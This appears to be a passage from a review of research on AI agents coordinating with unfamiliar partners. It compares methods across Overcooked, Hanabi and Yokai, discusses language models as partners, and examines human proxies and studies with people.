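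You et al. also tested the rule for choosing training kitchens on its own. Both their method and PLR did better with the human proxy in all five kitchens when they chose by score instead of regret. In cross-play, the regret-based methods did worse than training on random kitchens. Ruhdorfer et al. similarly found that PLR and ACCEL scored lower than the random generator.

However, PAIRED also relies on regret, and it was the best method in OGC. The methods may perform differently because they estimate regret differently. PLR and ACCEL infer it from one agent's own results and predictions, while PAIRED compares two agents in the same kitchen. Poor estimates may lead a method to choose unhelpful kitchens even if regret itself is a good guide.

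Choosing by score favors impossible kitchens, because they always have the lowest possible score. You and colleagues' method would probably fill its stores with them in Ruhdorfer and colleagues' setup, where a quarter of random kitchens are impossible. The method works only because the generator checks the kitchens first. Even with that check, You and colleagues say that it can choose combinations that are too hard for the agent to learn from.

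### What counts as a new kitchen?

The studies of CEC and OGC give very different impressions of how well agents can cope with a new kitchen, and they use "held-out" in different senses.

Jha and colleagues held out the standard kitchens by checking object positions, but the walls of those kitchens were in the training set. Their 100 additional test kitchens come from the same generator, so each has one of the five wall plans seen in training. By McKee and colleagues' measure, CEC's training set is enormous, but it contains only five wall plans, or ten counting rotated versions separately.

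The test still isn't trivial, because moving a pot and a serving point can change which route is best and which player should do what. The generator also adds two sets of objects to every kitchen, so CEC agents never trained in the original Cramped Room, which has one pot and one serving point. Single-kitchen agents, which had also seen one of those wall plans, scored nothing. The results show that CEC agents can handle new arrangements of objects, but leave open whether they can handle new rooms.

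In OGC, neither the objects nor the walls of the test kitchens come from the training set. Ruhdorfer et al. describe CEC's setting as a reduced version of their own and say that CEC's designer has access to the test layouts. You et al. also test in kitchens with new walls, but their generator produces kitchens of only one size.

*Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) uses yet another definition. Its agents train in four of the standard kitchens and then play in Coordination Ring, where the walls are new to them. In that respect, the test is stricter than CEC's. But it has only one test kitchen, and an agent could do well because Coordination Ring happens to suit it.

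Ruhdorfer and colleagues also retrained CEC agents and tested them in their 32 transformed kitchens. The CEC agents averaged 0.46 points, or about one soup in 43 games. In the same kitchens, agents trained with PAIRED averaged 19.9 points, and agents trained in random kitchens averaged 13.1. Ruhdorfer and colleagues conclude that CEC agents learn brittle strategies tied to the five standard layouts.

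That explanation is plausible because the agents had never seen other walls. But agents trained with PLR and ACCEL did just as badly, averaging 0.5 and 0.9, although they had practised in kitchens with many different walls. So a score near zero can have other causes, which the experiment doesn't rule out.

The retrained agents may have been worse than the originals. Ruhdorfer and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and don't say how long they trained the agents or what network they used. CEC was still improving after 3 billion steps, and it failed to learn properly without a network that has memory. If the retrained agents had only the 400 million steps that Ruhdorfer and colleagues gave their own agents, they had 13 percent of the original training. Testing them in the standard kitchens as well would help identify the cause. If they scored around 130 there and almost nothing in the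 transformed kitchens, the problem would be the new layouts rather than the training.

The format of the kitchens could also be responsible. CEC agents trained on a 9 × 9 grid with extra walls around the kitchen and two of every object. If the transformed kitchens sit elsewhere on the grid or contain fewer objects, the agents may fail for reasons that have little to do with the shape of the room. Such agents would still be brittle, but slightly more varied training might solve the problem.

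Ruhdorfer and colleagues also say that the agents can't adapt to unfamiliar partners, but this result is weak evidence for that, because they paired the agents with copies of themselves in the transformed kitchens.

Jha and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. The closest to one is a later study by Zhang and colleagues, which shares two authors with the CEC paper. It cites OGC as one of the few studies that train across layouts but doesn't discuss the result. Jha and colleagues had criticised the first version of OGC in their paper because it could generate impossible kitchens. That criticism is fair for the training, but it doesn't apply to the 32 test kitchens, because the PAIRED agents did serve soup in them.

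Outsiders may find it hard to check the retraining, because the public code repository for *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* lists files from June 2024, before the CEC paper came out.

A fairer test would train CEC on four of the wall plans and test it on the fifth, holding out each plan in turn. The grid and number of objects would stay the same, so only the walls would be unfamiliar. If the agents still did well, Ruhdorfer and colleagues' explanation would be wrong. If they failed, it would show that moving objects around a few wall plans doesn't provide enough variety to prepare an agent for a new one.

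### Changing the partner and the kitchen together

Zhang and colleagues developed Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), which combines CEC with FCP. As in FCP, the agent trains with a frozen pool of partners of varied skill, but the partners are CEC agents and all training takes place across generated kitchens. The objective is the average of S(A, P, M) over partners P and kitchens M.

The agent also learns to predict what the game will look like after its next action, and to do this well it has to anticipate what its partner will do. Zhang and colleagues added this prediction task because Jha and colleagues' attempt to combine varied partners and kitchens had worked poorly. CECP's cross-play score is clearly lower without it.

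The method was tested in a simple foraging game before Overcooked. The game has two goals, and the two players earn a reward only if they both reach the same one and stay there. Self-play and FCP agents failed when the goals were in new places. CEC agents handled the new places well with a familiar partner, but scored lower with a new one. When the goal locations and the partner were both new, CEC agents scored about half as much as CECP agents.

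This weakens Jha and colleagues' main finding that varied kitchens can replace varied partners. The finding held in Overcooked and in the basic version of Dual Destination, but only partly in foraging, possibly because a convention can survive changes in layout. For example, a CEC agent might learn to go to whichever goal is further left. That rule works with a copy of itself wherever the goals are, so nothing in training discourages it, but an unfamiliar partner may have learned to go to the goal on the right.

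Jha and colleagues' appendix contains a similar result. They made a version of Dual Destination with two pairs of goals, green and pink, so the players have to agree on a colour as well as on who goes where. In the standard arrangement, CEC scored 0.404, compared with 0.931 in the original game, though this was still better than the population-based method's 0.251. CEC therefore lost more than half of its score when the players had an extra choice to agree on, although Jha and colleagues describe the reduction as slight.

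CEC agents form conventions in Overcooked too. Zhang and colleagues found that when holding an onion in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring, some CEC agents preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. The researchers also measured how differently the agents in each training pool act in the same situations, where 0 means they all act alike. The average over the five kitchens was 0.30 for CEC agents and 0.31 for FCP's partners, which had trained in a single kitchen. CEC agents were more alike than FCP's partners in Coordination Ring but less alike in Asymmetric Advantages. Varying the kitchen therefore doesn't generally lead agents to play the same way.

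In Overcooked, CECP scored higher in cross-play than CEC and the single-kitchen methods, both in the standard kitchens and in 100 generated ones. It also did best when paired with human proxies and, in two kitchens, with people.

CECP's lead over CEC may partly reflect its extra training. Each agent trains for 3 billion steps, so a CECP agent and its six training partners use 21 billion in total, seven times as many as a single CEC agent. Since CEC was still improving when its training ended, a fair comparison would train it for longer. Longer training would probably help less in foraging if the problem there is a convention, because an agent that practises only with a copy of itself has no reason to abandon its conventions.

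CECP also uses CEC's generator, so its 100 generated test kitchens have the same five wall plans as its training kitchens. Zhang and colleagues don't report how CECP performs in OGC's transformed kitchens.

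## Do gains carry over from one game to another?

A CEC agent can play in an Overcooked kitchen it has never seen because every kitchen has the same rules and six actions. It can't play Hanabi, because a Hanabi network takes in a string of bits that encodes hands, hints and stacks, and picks from a fixed list of plays, discards and hints, none of which has a counterpart in Overcooked. For trained agents, transfer between games therefore mostly means that a training method that beats others in one game still beats them when researchers apply it afresh in a second. Language models are a separate case because one model can read the rules of many games and answer in words.

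### What each method needs from a game

Three methods for playing with strangers have results in more than one game. The oldest is Other-Play, which shuffles interchangeable labels during training. Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies (π¹, π²) with the highest expected score J(π¹, π²). Hu and colleagues changed the target to

the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all φ in Φ

Here Φ is the set of the game's symmetries, the ways of relabelling situations and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Hu and colleagues proved that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can't do better with a different learning rule, provided the game has no labels the two designers could rely on.

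The designer has to supply Φ, the set of symmetries, which differs in every game. Hanabi's five colours are interchangeable, which gives 120 relabellings. In OvercookedV2, Gessler and colleagues could not define one set for the whole environment because the symmetries depend on the layout.

The second method needs no such list. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* illustrates it with a game in which two players each press one of three buttons. They earn 2 points if both press the first or both press the second, lose 2 if one presses the first and the other the second, and earn 1 if either presses the third. Self-play agents settle on the first or second button and earn 2 points with their own copies, but agents trained separately choose different buttons half the time and average zero. Other-Play randomly swaps the labels of the first two buttons,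 so its agents learn to press the third and earn 1 point with any partner.

High-entropy training leads to the same choice by using a large entropy coefficient, which increases the bonus agents get for varying their actions. Once the coefficient is high enough, the agents in every training run of this game come to prefer the third button. After training, they always take the action they rate highest.

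The third method, Off-Belief Learning, requires a belief model, a second network that estimates the hidden part of the game from what the agent has seen. In Hanabi, it predicts the agent's own cards. Another game needs a new belief model.

### What Yokai tests that Hanabi doesn't

By 2025, agents from separate training runs could play two-player Hanabi together almost perfectly, so the game could no longer show which method was better. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026), in *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, proposed a replacement based on the card game Yokai. (Ruhdorfer and Bortoletto also led the work on the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge.)

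Yokai players must sort face-down cards into groups of the same colour without talking. On each turn, a player privately looks at two cards, moves one card, and then either turns over a hint card or places a hint card that is already face up. A hint card shows one or more colours and is placed on top of one of the face-down cards. Nobody can look at or move the covered card afterwards. The smallest version has nine cards in three colours and, for two players, four hint cards.

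Hints in Hanabi are always true and the hidden cards stay in a few fixed places, while hints in Yokai can be ambiguous or wrong and the cards move around the table. No Yokai player sees the whole board, so players have to work out what their partner knows from which cards the partner looked at and where those cards went.

Players can also end the game at the start of a turn, which has no equivalent in Hanabi. If the cards are correctly sorted, the team earns 5 points for each hint card still face down, 2 for each turned over but not placed, and 1 for each placed correctly, and loses 1 for each placed wrongly. If the cards are not sorted, the team gets nothing for its unused hints. Two players who use all four hints correctly take eight turns and earn 4 points. If they stop after six turns, with three hints placed correctly and one still face down, they earn 8. If they were certain to win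 by playing on, stopping would be better only if the chance that the cards are already sorted were above 50 percent.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained 12 agents per method for a billion steps each. They wanted to measure coordination and not memory, so they kept showing each agent the colours of cards it had already looked at. These are the two-player results:

| Method | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Early endings won, self-play | Early endings won, cross-play |
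|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 7.5 | 1.6 | 92% | 50% |
| High entropy | 7.5 | 4.1 | 99% | 69% |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 | 93% | 83% |
| Off-Belief Learning (best of five levels) | 4.5 | 2.8 | 89% | 78% |

With their training partners, ordinary self-play agents nearly always stopped at the right time. With unfamiliar partners, they stopped early less often and were wrong half the time when they did. Five human participants playing without the memory aid averaged 5.7 points over 25 games. Ruhdorfer and colleagues offer that figure only as a rough illustration because the group was so small. Without the aid, Other-Play agents scored zero, and a network with a stronger memory raised this only to 0.3.

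### Do the rankings hold?

The next table shows cross-play scores from three games. The OvercookedV2 column averages the six layouts that Gessler and colleagues designed to require coordination. The scores in the other two columns are from two-player games.

| Method | Hanabi | OvercookedV2 | Yokai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 15.45 | −17 | 1.6 |
| Other-Play | 22.07 | 15 | 4.8 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.30 | not tested | 2.8 |
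| High entropy | 24.45 | not tested | 4.1 |

Other-Play scores higher than ordinary self-play in all three games, so its gain seems to carry over. The size of the gain in Hanabi is uncertain because Other-Play's score there dates from 2020, while the rest of the column comes from a 2025 study with different networks. In OvercookedV2, Other-Play isn't clearly the best method, since FCP averages 16.

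The ranking of the three specialised methods doesn't carry over from Hanabi to Yokai. In Hanabi, high entropy comes first, Off-Belief Learning second and Other-Play third. In Yokai, Ruhdorfer and colleagues report Other-Play first, high entropy second and Off-Belief Learning third. They warn that progress measured on one benchmark may be specific to it.

Part of this reversal is within the margin of error. Other-Play leads high entropy by 0.7 points in Yokai, but the standard error of the high-entropy score alone is 0.8, so the order of those two could easily change with new training runs. Other-Play's 2.0-point lead over Off-Belief Learning is much more certain. It is about six times its standard error, even though the table shows Off-Belief Learning at its best level. Other-Play's own score also seems reliable, because the 11 implementations that Wolski and colleagues tested in Yokai averaged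 almost the same score.

Off-Belief Learning may do better in Yokai with refinement. Ruhdorfer and colleagues believe they are the first to implement it outside Hanabi. Its agents also scored lowest with their own training partners, so unfamiliar partners don't fully explain their low cross-play score. But the method also has disadvantages in this game, because its belief model has to treat every hint as possibly misleading, and each training step has to simulate eight further steps of play, compared with two in Hanabi. Neglect by a rival group is unlikely to explain the low scores, because Jakob Foerster helped develop all three methods and co-authored the Yokai study.

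### The settings behind a method's name

Other-Play's gain in Yokai depended heavily on which symmetries Ruhdorfer and colleagues gave it. Shuffling the colours is enough in Hanabi, but in Yokai it produced a cross-play score of only 2.1, compared with 1.6 for ordinary self-play. Agents could still form habits about places, such as collecting a certain colour in one corner. Rotating the board as well raised the score to 4.8, and rotation alone did equally well. A researcher who used only the Hanabi version would have concluded that Other-Play barely works in Yokai.

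The entropy coefficient mattered just as much. Other-Play scored 1.1 in Yokai with a coefficient of 0.01, 4.8 with 0.05 and 0 with 0.08. Raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05 therefore changed the score five times as much as switching between Other-Play and high entropy.

An entropy coefficient that counts as high in one game can be the baseline in another. In Hanabi, 0.05 counts as high and produces the record cross-play score of 24.45, compared with 15.45 for 0.01. In Yokai, 0.05 is the setting of the ordinary self-play baseline, which scores 1.6, and the high-entropy agents used 0.07. So the advice to try larger coefficients carries over, but the best value has to be found again in each game. Researchers searching for it also need to guard against the selection effect described earlier. The Hanabi study did so by picking 0.05 from a range of values and then training new agents with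 it for the reported score.

### Why high entropy works in some games

The gain from a high entropy coefficient is very large in Hanabi, especially with more than two players. In four-player games, agents with a low coefficient averaged 0.31 points with unfamiliar partners, while agents with a high one averaged over 24. In the original Overcooked kitchens, cross-play scores could keep improving up to a coefficient of 0.50, although earlier studies had used at most 0.1. In Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the coefficient was so high that the agents no longer learned to play.

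*High Entropy Regularization* gives a likely reason, using versions of the Cat-Dog game that deduct different numbers of points for showing Bob the pet. When the deduction is 3 points, high-entropy agents learn to show him the pet, which leaves them with 7 points after a correct guess. When the deduction is 8, they end the game for 1 point, even though showing him the pet would leave them with 2 after a correct guess.

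The bonus for varied actions makes Bob guess wrong some of the time during training, even when he can see the pet. If he guesses correctly with probability q, giving up 3 points leaves an average score of 20q − 13, which beats ending the game when q is above 70 percent. Giving up 8 points leaves 20q − 18, so q must be above 95 percent. Some plans are worth learning only if the partner is almost perfectly reliable, and high-entropy training makes partners unreliable. Stopping early in Yokai may well be such a plan, because one careless move by either player can ruin the board.

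In three-player Yokai, high-entropy agents ended the game on their first move. They scored 0.9 with both training partners and strangers, because the cards were already sorted in about 4 percent of games and an immediate win is worth 25 points. This closed the gap between the two scores without any cooperation.

### Is Yokai harder for the right reason?

Ruhdorfer and colleagues argue that coordination makes two-player Yokai hard, because agents do well with their training partners and badly with strangers. If the game were too difficult to learn, agents should have scored low with both. They don't extend this argument to the larger versions, where agents fail even with their training partners. They recommend that others use the nine-card version with the memory aid.

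Their argument rules out a game that is too hard to learn, but not poor state coverage. In the Button Game, Bob also scored perfectly with his own Alice and failed with others, only because he had never seen their light bulbs. Yokai has between about 1,000 and 3,000 possible actions depending on the version, so strangers could easily produce boards that an agent never met in training. Ruhdorfer and colleagues also found that card colours were harder to read from an agent's internal state when it played with a stranger. They take this as a sign that the agents lose track of what is going on, which either cause could explain. Training Yokai agents from one another's positions, as Gessler and colleagues did in Overcooked, would help separate the two.

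### A newer method in three games

Benintendi and colleagues identified a kind of problem that Other-Play can't solve even with a perfect list of symmetries. In their Card Alignment Game, two players have to pick the same card out of five, and each sees the colours and positions in a different order. Other-Play removes habits such as "always pick green" but replaces them with nothing, so two agents can only guess, and they match one time in five.

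MATE shows each agent where its partner is looking and trains it to look at objects the partner will look at next. It had the highest average cross-play score in the card game, in the one OvercookedV2 layout tested, and in Level-Based Foraging, where two players have to stand at the same apple to collect it. Results from three games are better evidence that the method is general than three results from one game would be.

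But MATE's agents also receive information that the other methods' agents don't. In the card game, an agent that sees its partner's attention can effectively see which card the partner is considering. An agent built with a different method would not share its attention, and a person would need an eye tracker to share theirs. The gain may therefore carry over to other games more easily than to other kinds of partner.

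### From two players to five

Even within Hanabi, a trained agent usually can't switch from two players to three, because an additional hand changes the layout of the bit string it takes as input and an additional partner lengthens the list of possible hints. Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* by describing the game in words, so that an additional player only adds a sentence about another hand.

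Sudhakar and colleagues' agent, R3D2, uses a small language model to turn the situation and each possible action into numbers, then estimates how many points each action will bring. Because it rates actions one at a time, it can handle any number of them. They trained some agents on games with a fixed number of players and others on games with two to five players, giving both groups the same amount of training. To test transfer, they filled some seats in a five-player game, for example, with agents trained on five-player games and the rest with agents trained on two-player games. These agents also had not trained with one another.

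The mixed teams played well together, and agents trained on larger games tended to do better at other sizes than agents trained on smaller games. Agents trained on all four sizes could compete at each size with agents trained only on that size. Sudhakar and colleagues also built a version that read the text but still chose from a fixed list of actions. It transferred less well, especially from games with many possible actions to games with few, so the written description was only part of what made transfer work.

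R3D2 trains in ordinary self-play, yet its agents did about as well with agents from other training runs as with copies of themselves. They also worked with agents trained by other methods. A plain self-play agent, the least flexible partner in the test, scored higher with R3D2 than with an Off-Belief Learning agent. Sudhakar and colleagues think this is because two situations that differ only in colour look almost identical when described in words, so the agent handles the symmetry without being given it explicitly. If so, the way the game is presented matters as much here as the training method, as it did with the change of view in OvercookedV2.

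The same experiments cast some doubt on Other-Play's gain in Hanabi. Its agents did clearly worse with agents from other runs of the same method than with copies of themselves. This surprised Sudhakar and colleagues, who suspect that some runs had not made good use of the symmetries. With only three agents per method, one poor run can change the average a lot.

R3D2's transfer is narrower than the word "generalist" suggests, because it is between versions of Hanabi with different numbers of players. Hints, discards and stacks work the same way with two players as with five, and knowledge such as "never discard a 5" applies at every player count. Moving from two-player to five-player Hanabi is more like changing the kitchen layout in Overcooked than switching to a new game.

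### Many games with unfamiliar players

Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games that DeepMind released in 2021, takes a broader approach. Each game has its own map and rules. Some are purely cooperative, including kitchens modelled on Overcooked, while in others players are tempted to take more than their share of a common resource. Each test scenario combines a game with background players that the tested agents have not trained with. The tested agents are in the majority in some scenarios and in the minority in others.

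In the notation used earlier, Melting Pot averages S(A, P, M) over many partners and many games. But researchers normally train a separate group of agents for each game, so a high average shows that the training method works in many games, not that one agent can move between them. Within each game, Melting Pot tests agents with new partners. These tests revealed weaknesses that the agents' training scores had not, consistent with the Overcooked results.

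Developers can still overfit their agents to a broad suite. The games and background players are public, so a developer can practise with the test partners. Whiteson and colleagues' distinction between open and secret tests applies here too. Several entries in a 2023 contest beat the organisers' baselines, but the contest used only a few of the games. Entrants who know which games will be used can tailor their agents to them, so a win in the contest is weaker evidence about the rest of the suite.

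### Language models across games

A language model can play a new game without a new network, so researchers can test the same agent in several games. The 2024 Concordia contest did this with scenarios written in plain text, ranging from negotiations to problems where a group has to act together. Entrants designed language-model agents, which the organisers tested with unfamiliar partners. The agents cooperated better in some scenarios than in others, and they had particular trouble when they needed to persuade others or enforce a norm.

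CooperBench, from 2026, tests cooperation on programming work instead of in a game. Two coding agents each add a different feature to the same program. The features are compatible, but the agents' changes can clash if they don't coordinate. Pairs succeeded less often than a single agent that added both features. The solo agent's result shows how hard the programming is, so the difference between the two results can be attributed to working together. A Hanabi score alone doesn't separate skill from coordination.

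Language models have improved a lot at Hanabi. Sudhakar and colleagues gave GPT-4 a written description of each situation and a list of legal moves, and it rarely scored above 3 or 4 points. They report that o3-mini did much better but still scored below trained agents. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points. The two studies used different prompts and all these models are now out of date, so the scores show progress but don't measure what current models can do. By late 2025, specialised agents were scoring over 24 with unfamiliar partners.

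Whether a better language model is also a better partner seems to depend on the task. In Hayler and colleagues' version of the Cat-Dog game, two small models found the safe plan that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro missed. That game rewards noticing that no convention exists, whereas Hanabi rewards careful deduction from true hints. The mixed Hanabi teams described earlier consisted of other models, Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini, so these results don't rank the same models in both games.

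### Has the model seen the game before?

A trained Hanabi agent starts with no knowledge of the game, whereas a language model's training data probably included the rules, strategy guides and many discussions of what each hint means. This knowledge is a legitimate advantage if the model will play Hanabi with people who have read the same guides. But its Hanabi results are weak evidence of how well it would play a game that nobody has written about, and they are hard to compare with a trained agent's because the two had different amounts of preparation.

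One way to check for this is to change a known game so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. In the published Cat-Dog game, the best plan with a stranger is to pay 5 points to show Bob the pet. If the price rises above 9 points, paying leaves less than 1 point, so Alice should end the game and take 1 point instead. A model that still pays is probably repeating a remembered solution. The versions with prices of 3 and 8 points would not reveal this, because paying is the best plan in both.

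Prompts can also be fitted to one game. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* tested models in Hanabi with three prompting set-ups and trained models on two new Hanabi datasets. Trying several prompts and keeping the best one is the same kind of selection as tuning the entropy coefficient, and the chosen wording may not help elsewhere. The general principles that Hayler and colleagues gave their models are easier to reuse because they don't depend on one game's rules, but their success in the Cat-Dog game doesn't show that they would help in Hanabi or in shared programming work.

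Further training on one game raises the same issue more strongly. Sudhakar and colleagues trained several small language models to imitate expert Hanabi play. The best averaged about 10 points, and using more than three quarters of the data brought no further improvement. LLaMA-7B, a larger model that they adjusted more lightly on similar data, played badly. Even if such training had worked perfectly, it would have shown only that the models could play Hanabi. To show that a language model has become better at cooperating, researchers would have to keep the model and its prompt unchanged during testing, run the old and new versions in several games that neither had practised, and see whether the new version does better in most of them.

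## Do results with simulated partners carry over to people?

Most of the partners in the experiments described so far were programs. Researchers use them because a program can play a thousand games overnight and stays the same from one method to the next, while people cost money, get tired and improve with practice. Some of these programs are other trained agents, and others are human proxies, which stand in for people. Researchers often treat a score with a proxy as a forecast of the score with a person. In the Overcooked studies of 2019 and 2021, the main gains with proxies also appeared with people, although the 2019 gain was smaller with people.

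### How a human proxy is made

The usual method is behaviour cloning. Researchers take recorded games and turn each moment into a training example, with the situation s as the input and the person's move a as the correct answer. They then adjust a network π to make the recorded moves as likely as possible, which means minimising

−(1/N) × the sum of log π(aᵢ | sᵢ) over all N examples.

The program gets no reward for serving soup and doesn't play the game while it learns.

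The datasets of recorded Overcooked games are small. Zhang and colleagues built their test proxies from about 30 percent of the games that Carroll and colleagues had released. Each proxy had five games to learn from, or three in Forced Coordination. A game lasts about 1,200 time steps, so each proxy had thousands of moves to copy, but those moves came from a handful of pairs at most. A score with such a proxy is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would perform with people who play differently.

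Small errors also add up. The clone learns only from situations that people reached in the recorded games. A move that nobody made can take it outside those situations, where its next move is little better than a guess. Suppose each move has a 1 percent chance of taking it somewhere it can't get out of. The chance of this happening during a 200-step game is then 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 percent. Ahmad and colleagues note that clones trained on little data can favour one action and occasionally stall unless random moves get them going again.

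A stalled partner can shrink or inflate the measured gain of one method over another. If the clone stands still in a third of the games and both methods score the same in those games, a 30-point gain shrinks to 20. But if one method is better at cooking alone, its gain grows, even though a person would not have left it to cook alone.

A simple clone also has no memory, so it can't learn to work around a rigid agent the way people seem to have done in Carroll and colleagues' study.

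Some headline gains were measured only with such clones. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn, 2024) presents Albatross, a method that estimates during the game how rational its partner is, on a scale that starts at random play, and responds accordingly. The paper reports a 37.6 percent improvement over the previous best method in Overcooked, measured with a cloned partner. Because Albatross is designed to use information about its partner's errors, its gain may depend especially on whether clones and people make the same kinds of mistakes.

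### Stronger proxies for Hanabi

With their Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, Dizdarević and colleagues tried to fix both the lack of data and the fragility. They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, a website where people play Hanabi, and used them to train clones of the players, using a network with memory of the game so far. Even with this much data, cloning alone produced players that scored zero in 11 to 18 percent of two-player games and 66 to 76 percent of three-player games when they played with copies of themselves.

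The researchers then trained the clones further with reinforcement learning, but penalised them for moving away from human play. This training minimises

(1 − λ) × L + λ × D

where L is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, D measures how far the program's choices differ from the original clone's, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, the program would remain a clone. With λ = 0, it could invent conventions of its own, and the researchers found that training without the penalty did produce programs that were weak or didn't fit human play. The four finished proxies, two for each number of players, almost never scored zero. They averaged about 23 points in two-player games and 21 in three-player games with copies of themselves.

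To check that the proxies still played like people, Dizdarević and colleagues had them predict moves in human games kept out of training. The two-player proxies' first choice matched the human's move 63 percent of the time, 3 to 8 percentage points less often than the clones' did. The three-player proxies' first choice matched 43 or 44 percent of the time. In two-player games, people gave a hint on 47 percent of the turns when one was possible, and the two proxies did so on 45 and 48 percent. When paired with the original clones, the proxies usually coordinated very well, but otherwise they tended to fail completely.

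The similar rate of hints is the weakest of these checks, because two groups of players could hint equally often and mean different things by their hints. The other two checks test whether the proxies share the conventions in the records. But none of the three involves a person playing with a proxy. Dizdarević and colleagues call that the ultimate validation and leave it to future work.

Even a perfect proxy of these players would represent a particular group. All the games follow the H-group conventions, a family of strategies popular on the site. The released two-player games average 23.4 points, and none scored below 13. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average of 17 for pairs of people on the same site. The two averages probably cover different players or games. An agent that does well with the proxies has shown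 that it can follow skilled players who share a system, but that ability may not help it with a beginner.

The proxies can respond to surprises within a game because their network stores information about earlier moves. But unlike a regular human partner, they don't learn from one game to the next.

### What the Hanabi challenge found

Dizdarević and colleagues keep the proxies on their own server. Entrants register their experiment in advance and receive a key for a single run of 1,000 games, played through an interface that doesn't reveal the full state of the game. They get 3,079 of the human games to develop their agents. This setup is close to the secret evaluation that Whiteson and colleagues recommended in 2011, and it largely prevents entrants from tuning their agents to the test partners.

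These are the mean scores with the proxies:

| Method | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | 21.0 | not tested |
| Trained with a clone of human play | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| FCP | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Other-Play | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Clone improved by penalised reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with the conventions in its prompt | 9.9 | 14.6 |
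| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.4 | 14.4 |
| Clone | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| The proxies themselves | 22.8 | 20.9 |

As in earlier tests, FCP and Other-Play each beat ordinary self-play here, by almost 4 points with two players and by more than 5 with three. This is the first test of FCP in Hanabi, so its gain over self-play extends beyond Overcooked. However, the researchers trained only one FCP agent and one self-play agent for each number of players.

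The size of a gain is harder to predict. Off-Belief Learning led Other-Play by 2.2 points in the two-player cross-play scores reported earlier, but leads by 7.1 with these proxies. In the original three-player test, its lead instead fell from 3.1 points in cross-play to 0.9 with Clone Bot, an older imitation of human players. The tests used different agents and numbers of players, so the human proxies may not be the only cause of these changes. Still, using the cross-play lead to forecast the lead with a human proxy would have given too low a figure in the first case and too high a figure in the second.

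Average scores also don't show how agents fail. Other-Play's median score with two players is 19, well above its mean of 13.9, because it usually does fairly well but sometimes loses all three lives. DeepSeek-R1, an early 2025 language model that newer models have overtaken, has a median of zero with two players, even with the conventions in its prompt, but 18 with three. It played only 100 games per setting, and Dizdarević and colleagues call the result preliminary.

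The challenge also measures how well agents predict human moves, but this is a poor guide to how well they play. Among the two-player entries, the plain clone predicts moves best but has the lowest score, while the agent trained with a clone is one of the worst at prediction and has the second-highest score. This suggests that a partner can be useful without acting as a person would. It is also a reason for caution about the proxies, since their accuracy at predicting moves is part of the evidence for them.

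An agent trained with a clone scored 22.6 in two-player games when the clone was built from the full set of records, compared with 19.4 when it was built from the released games. But the test proxies also come from the full set, so the higher-scoring agent had practised with a partner similar to the one it was tested with. The improvement might be smaller with people whose games are not in those records.

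### Hanabi with people

An older study shows that scores can miss things even when the partners are human. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had people play with two agents without knowing which was which. One, SmartBot, follows rules written by hand. The other had learned the game with Other-Play, then one of the best methods for training agents to play with unfamiliar partners.

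Siu and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between the two agents, but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every question and generally viewed the learned agent negatively. Other-Play's large gain over ordinary self-play in simulation therefore didn't give it a detectable scoring advantage over hand-written rules when it played with people. The two results are compatible, since the simulated gain was over a different baseline. But a reader who took "state of the art with strangers" to mean "a good partner for people" would have been misled.

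Siu and three colleagues later looked for measurements that would have predicted such preferences (*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*). They first measured AI agents without any people, then had 241 people play Hanabi with the agents. Several properties of an agent, including how varied its actions were and how well it played with other AI agents, predicted people's preferences better than the score a person and the agent achieved together. So tests with simulated partners may still help predict which agents people like, even where the game score doesn't. Having 241 participants makes each agent's rating more precise, but the correlations are across agents, so the finding needs to be tested on agents outside the study.

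Ratings are also hard to interpret without a human partner for comparison. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) includes this comparison in its Hanabi study, in which 94 people each played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with an agent that had learned by playing with the rule-based one. The paper uses this and two other studies, with 409 participants in total, to develop standard questionnaires about cooperation. Most of the Overcooked studies use their own short lists of questions, so their ratings are hard to compare.

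### Scores and ratings in the kitchen

Jha and colleagues tested CEC with 80 people recruited online, 40 in Counter Circuit and 40 in Coordination Ring. They chose these two kitchens because they considered them the hardest of the standard ones. Each person played 200-step games with the different agents in random order and answered seven questions after each game, including whether the agent had adapted to them and whether it was frustrating. Each game used an agent from a new training run.

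When paired with people, CEC agents outscored FCP agents but not E3T agents, although CEC had beaten E3T in simulated cross-play. The choice of kitchens may explain part of this reversal, since the simulated average covers all five. Another likely reason is that cross-play pairs agents trained by the same method, while both methods had the same kind of partner when they played with people.

People rated CEC above E3T. They found the CEC agents the most adaptive and least frustrating, and collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that this partly explains CEC's lower scores. An agent that yields to a person and follows their plan will deliver less soup if the plan is poor, while E3T may have tried harder to score points.

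A gain can therefore carry over to people on one measure and not on another. CEC's simulated lead over E3T appears to disappear with people when judged by score, but to hold up when judged by the ratings. Which measure matters more depends on the purpose. A restaurant might accept some annoyance for faster service, but few people would keep a household robot that constantly gets in their way.

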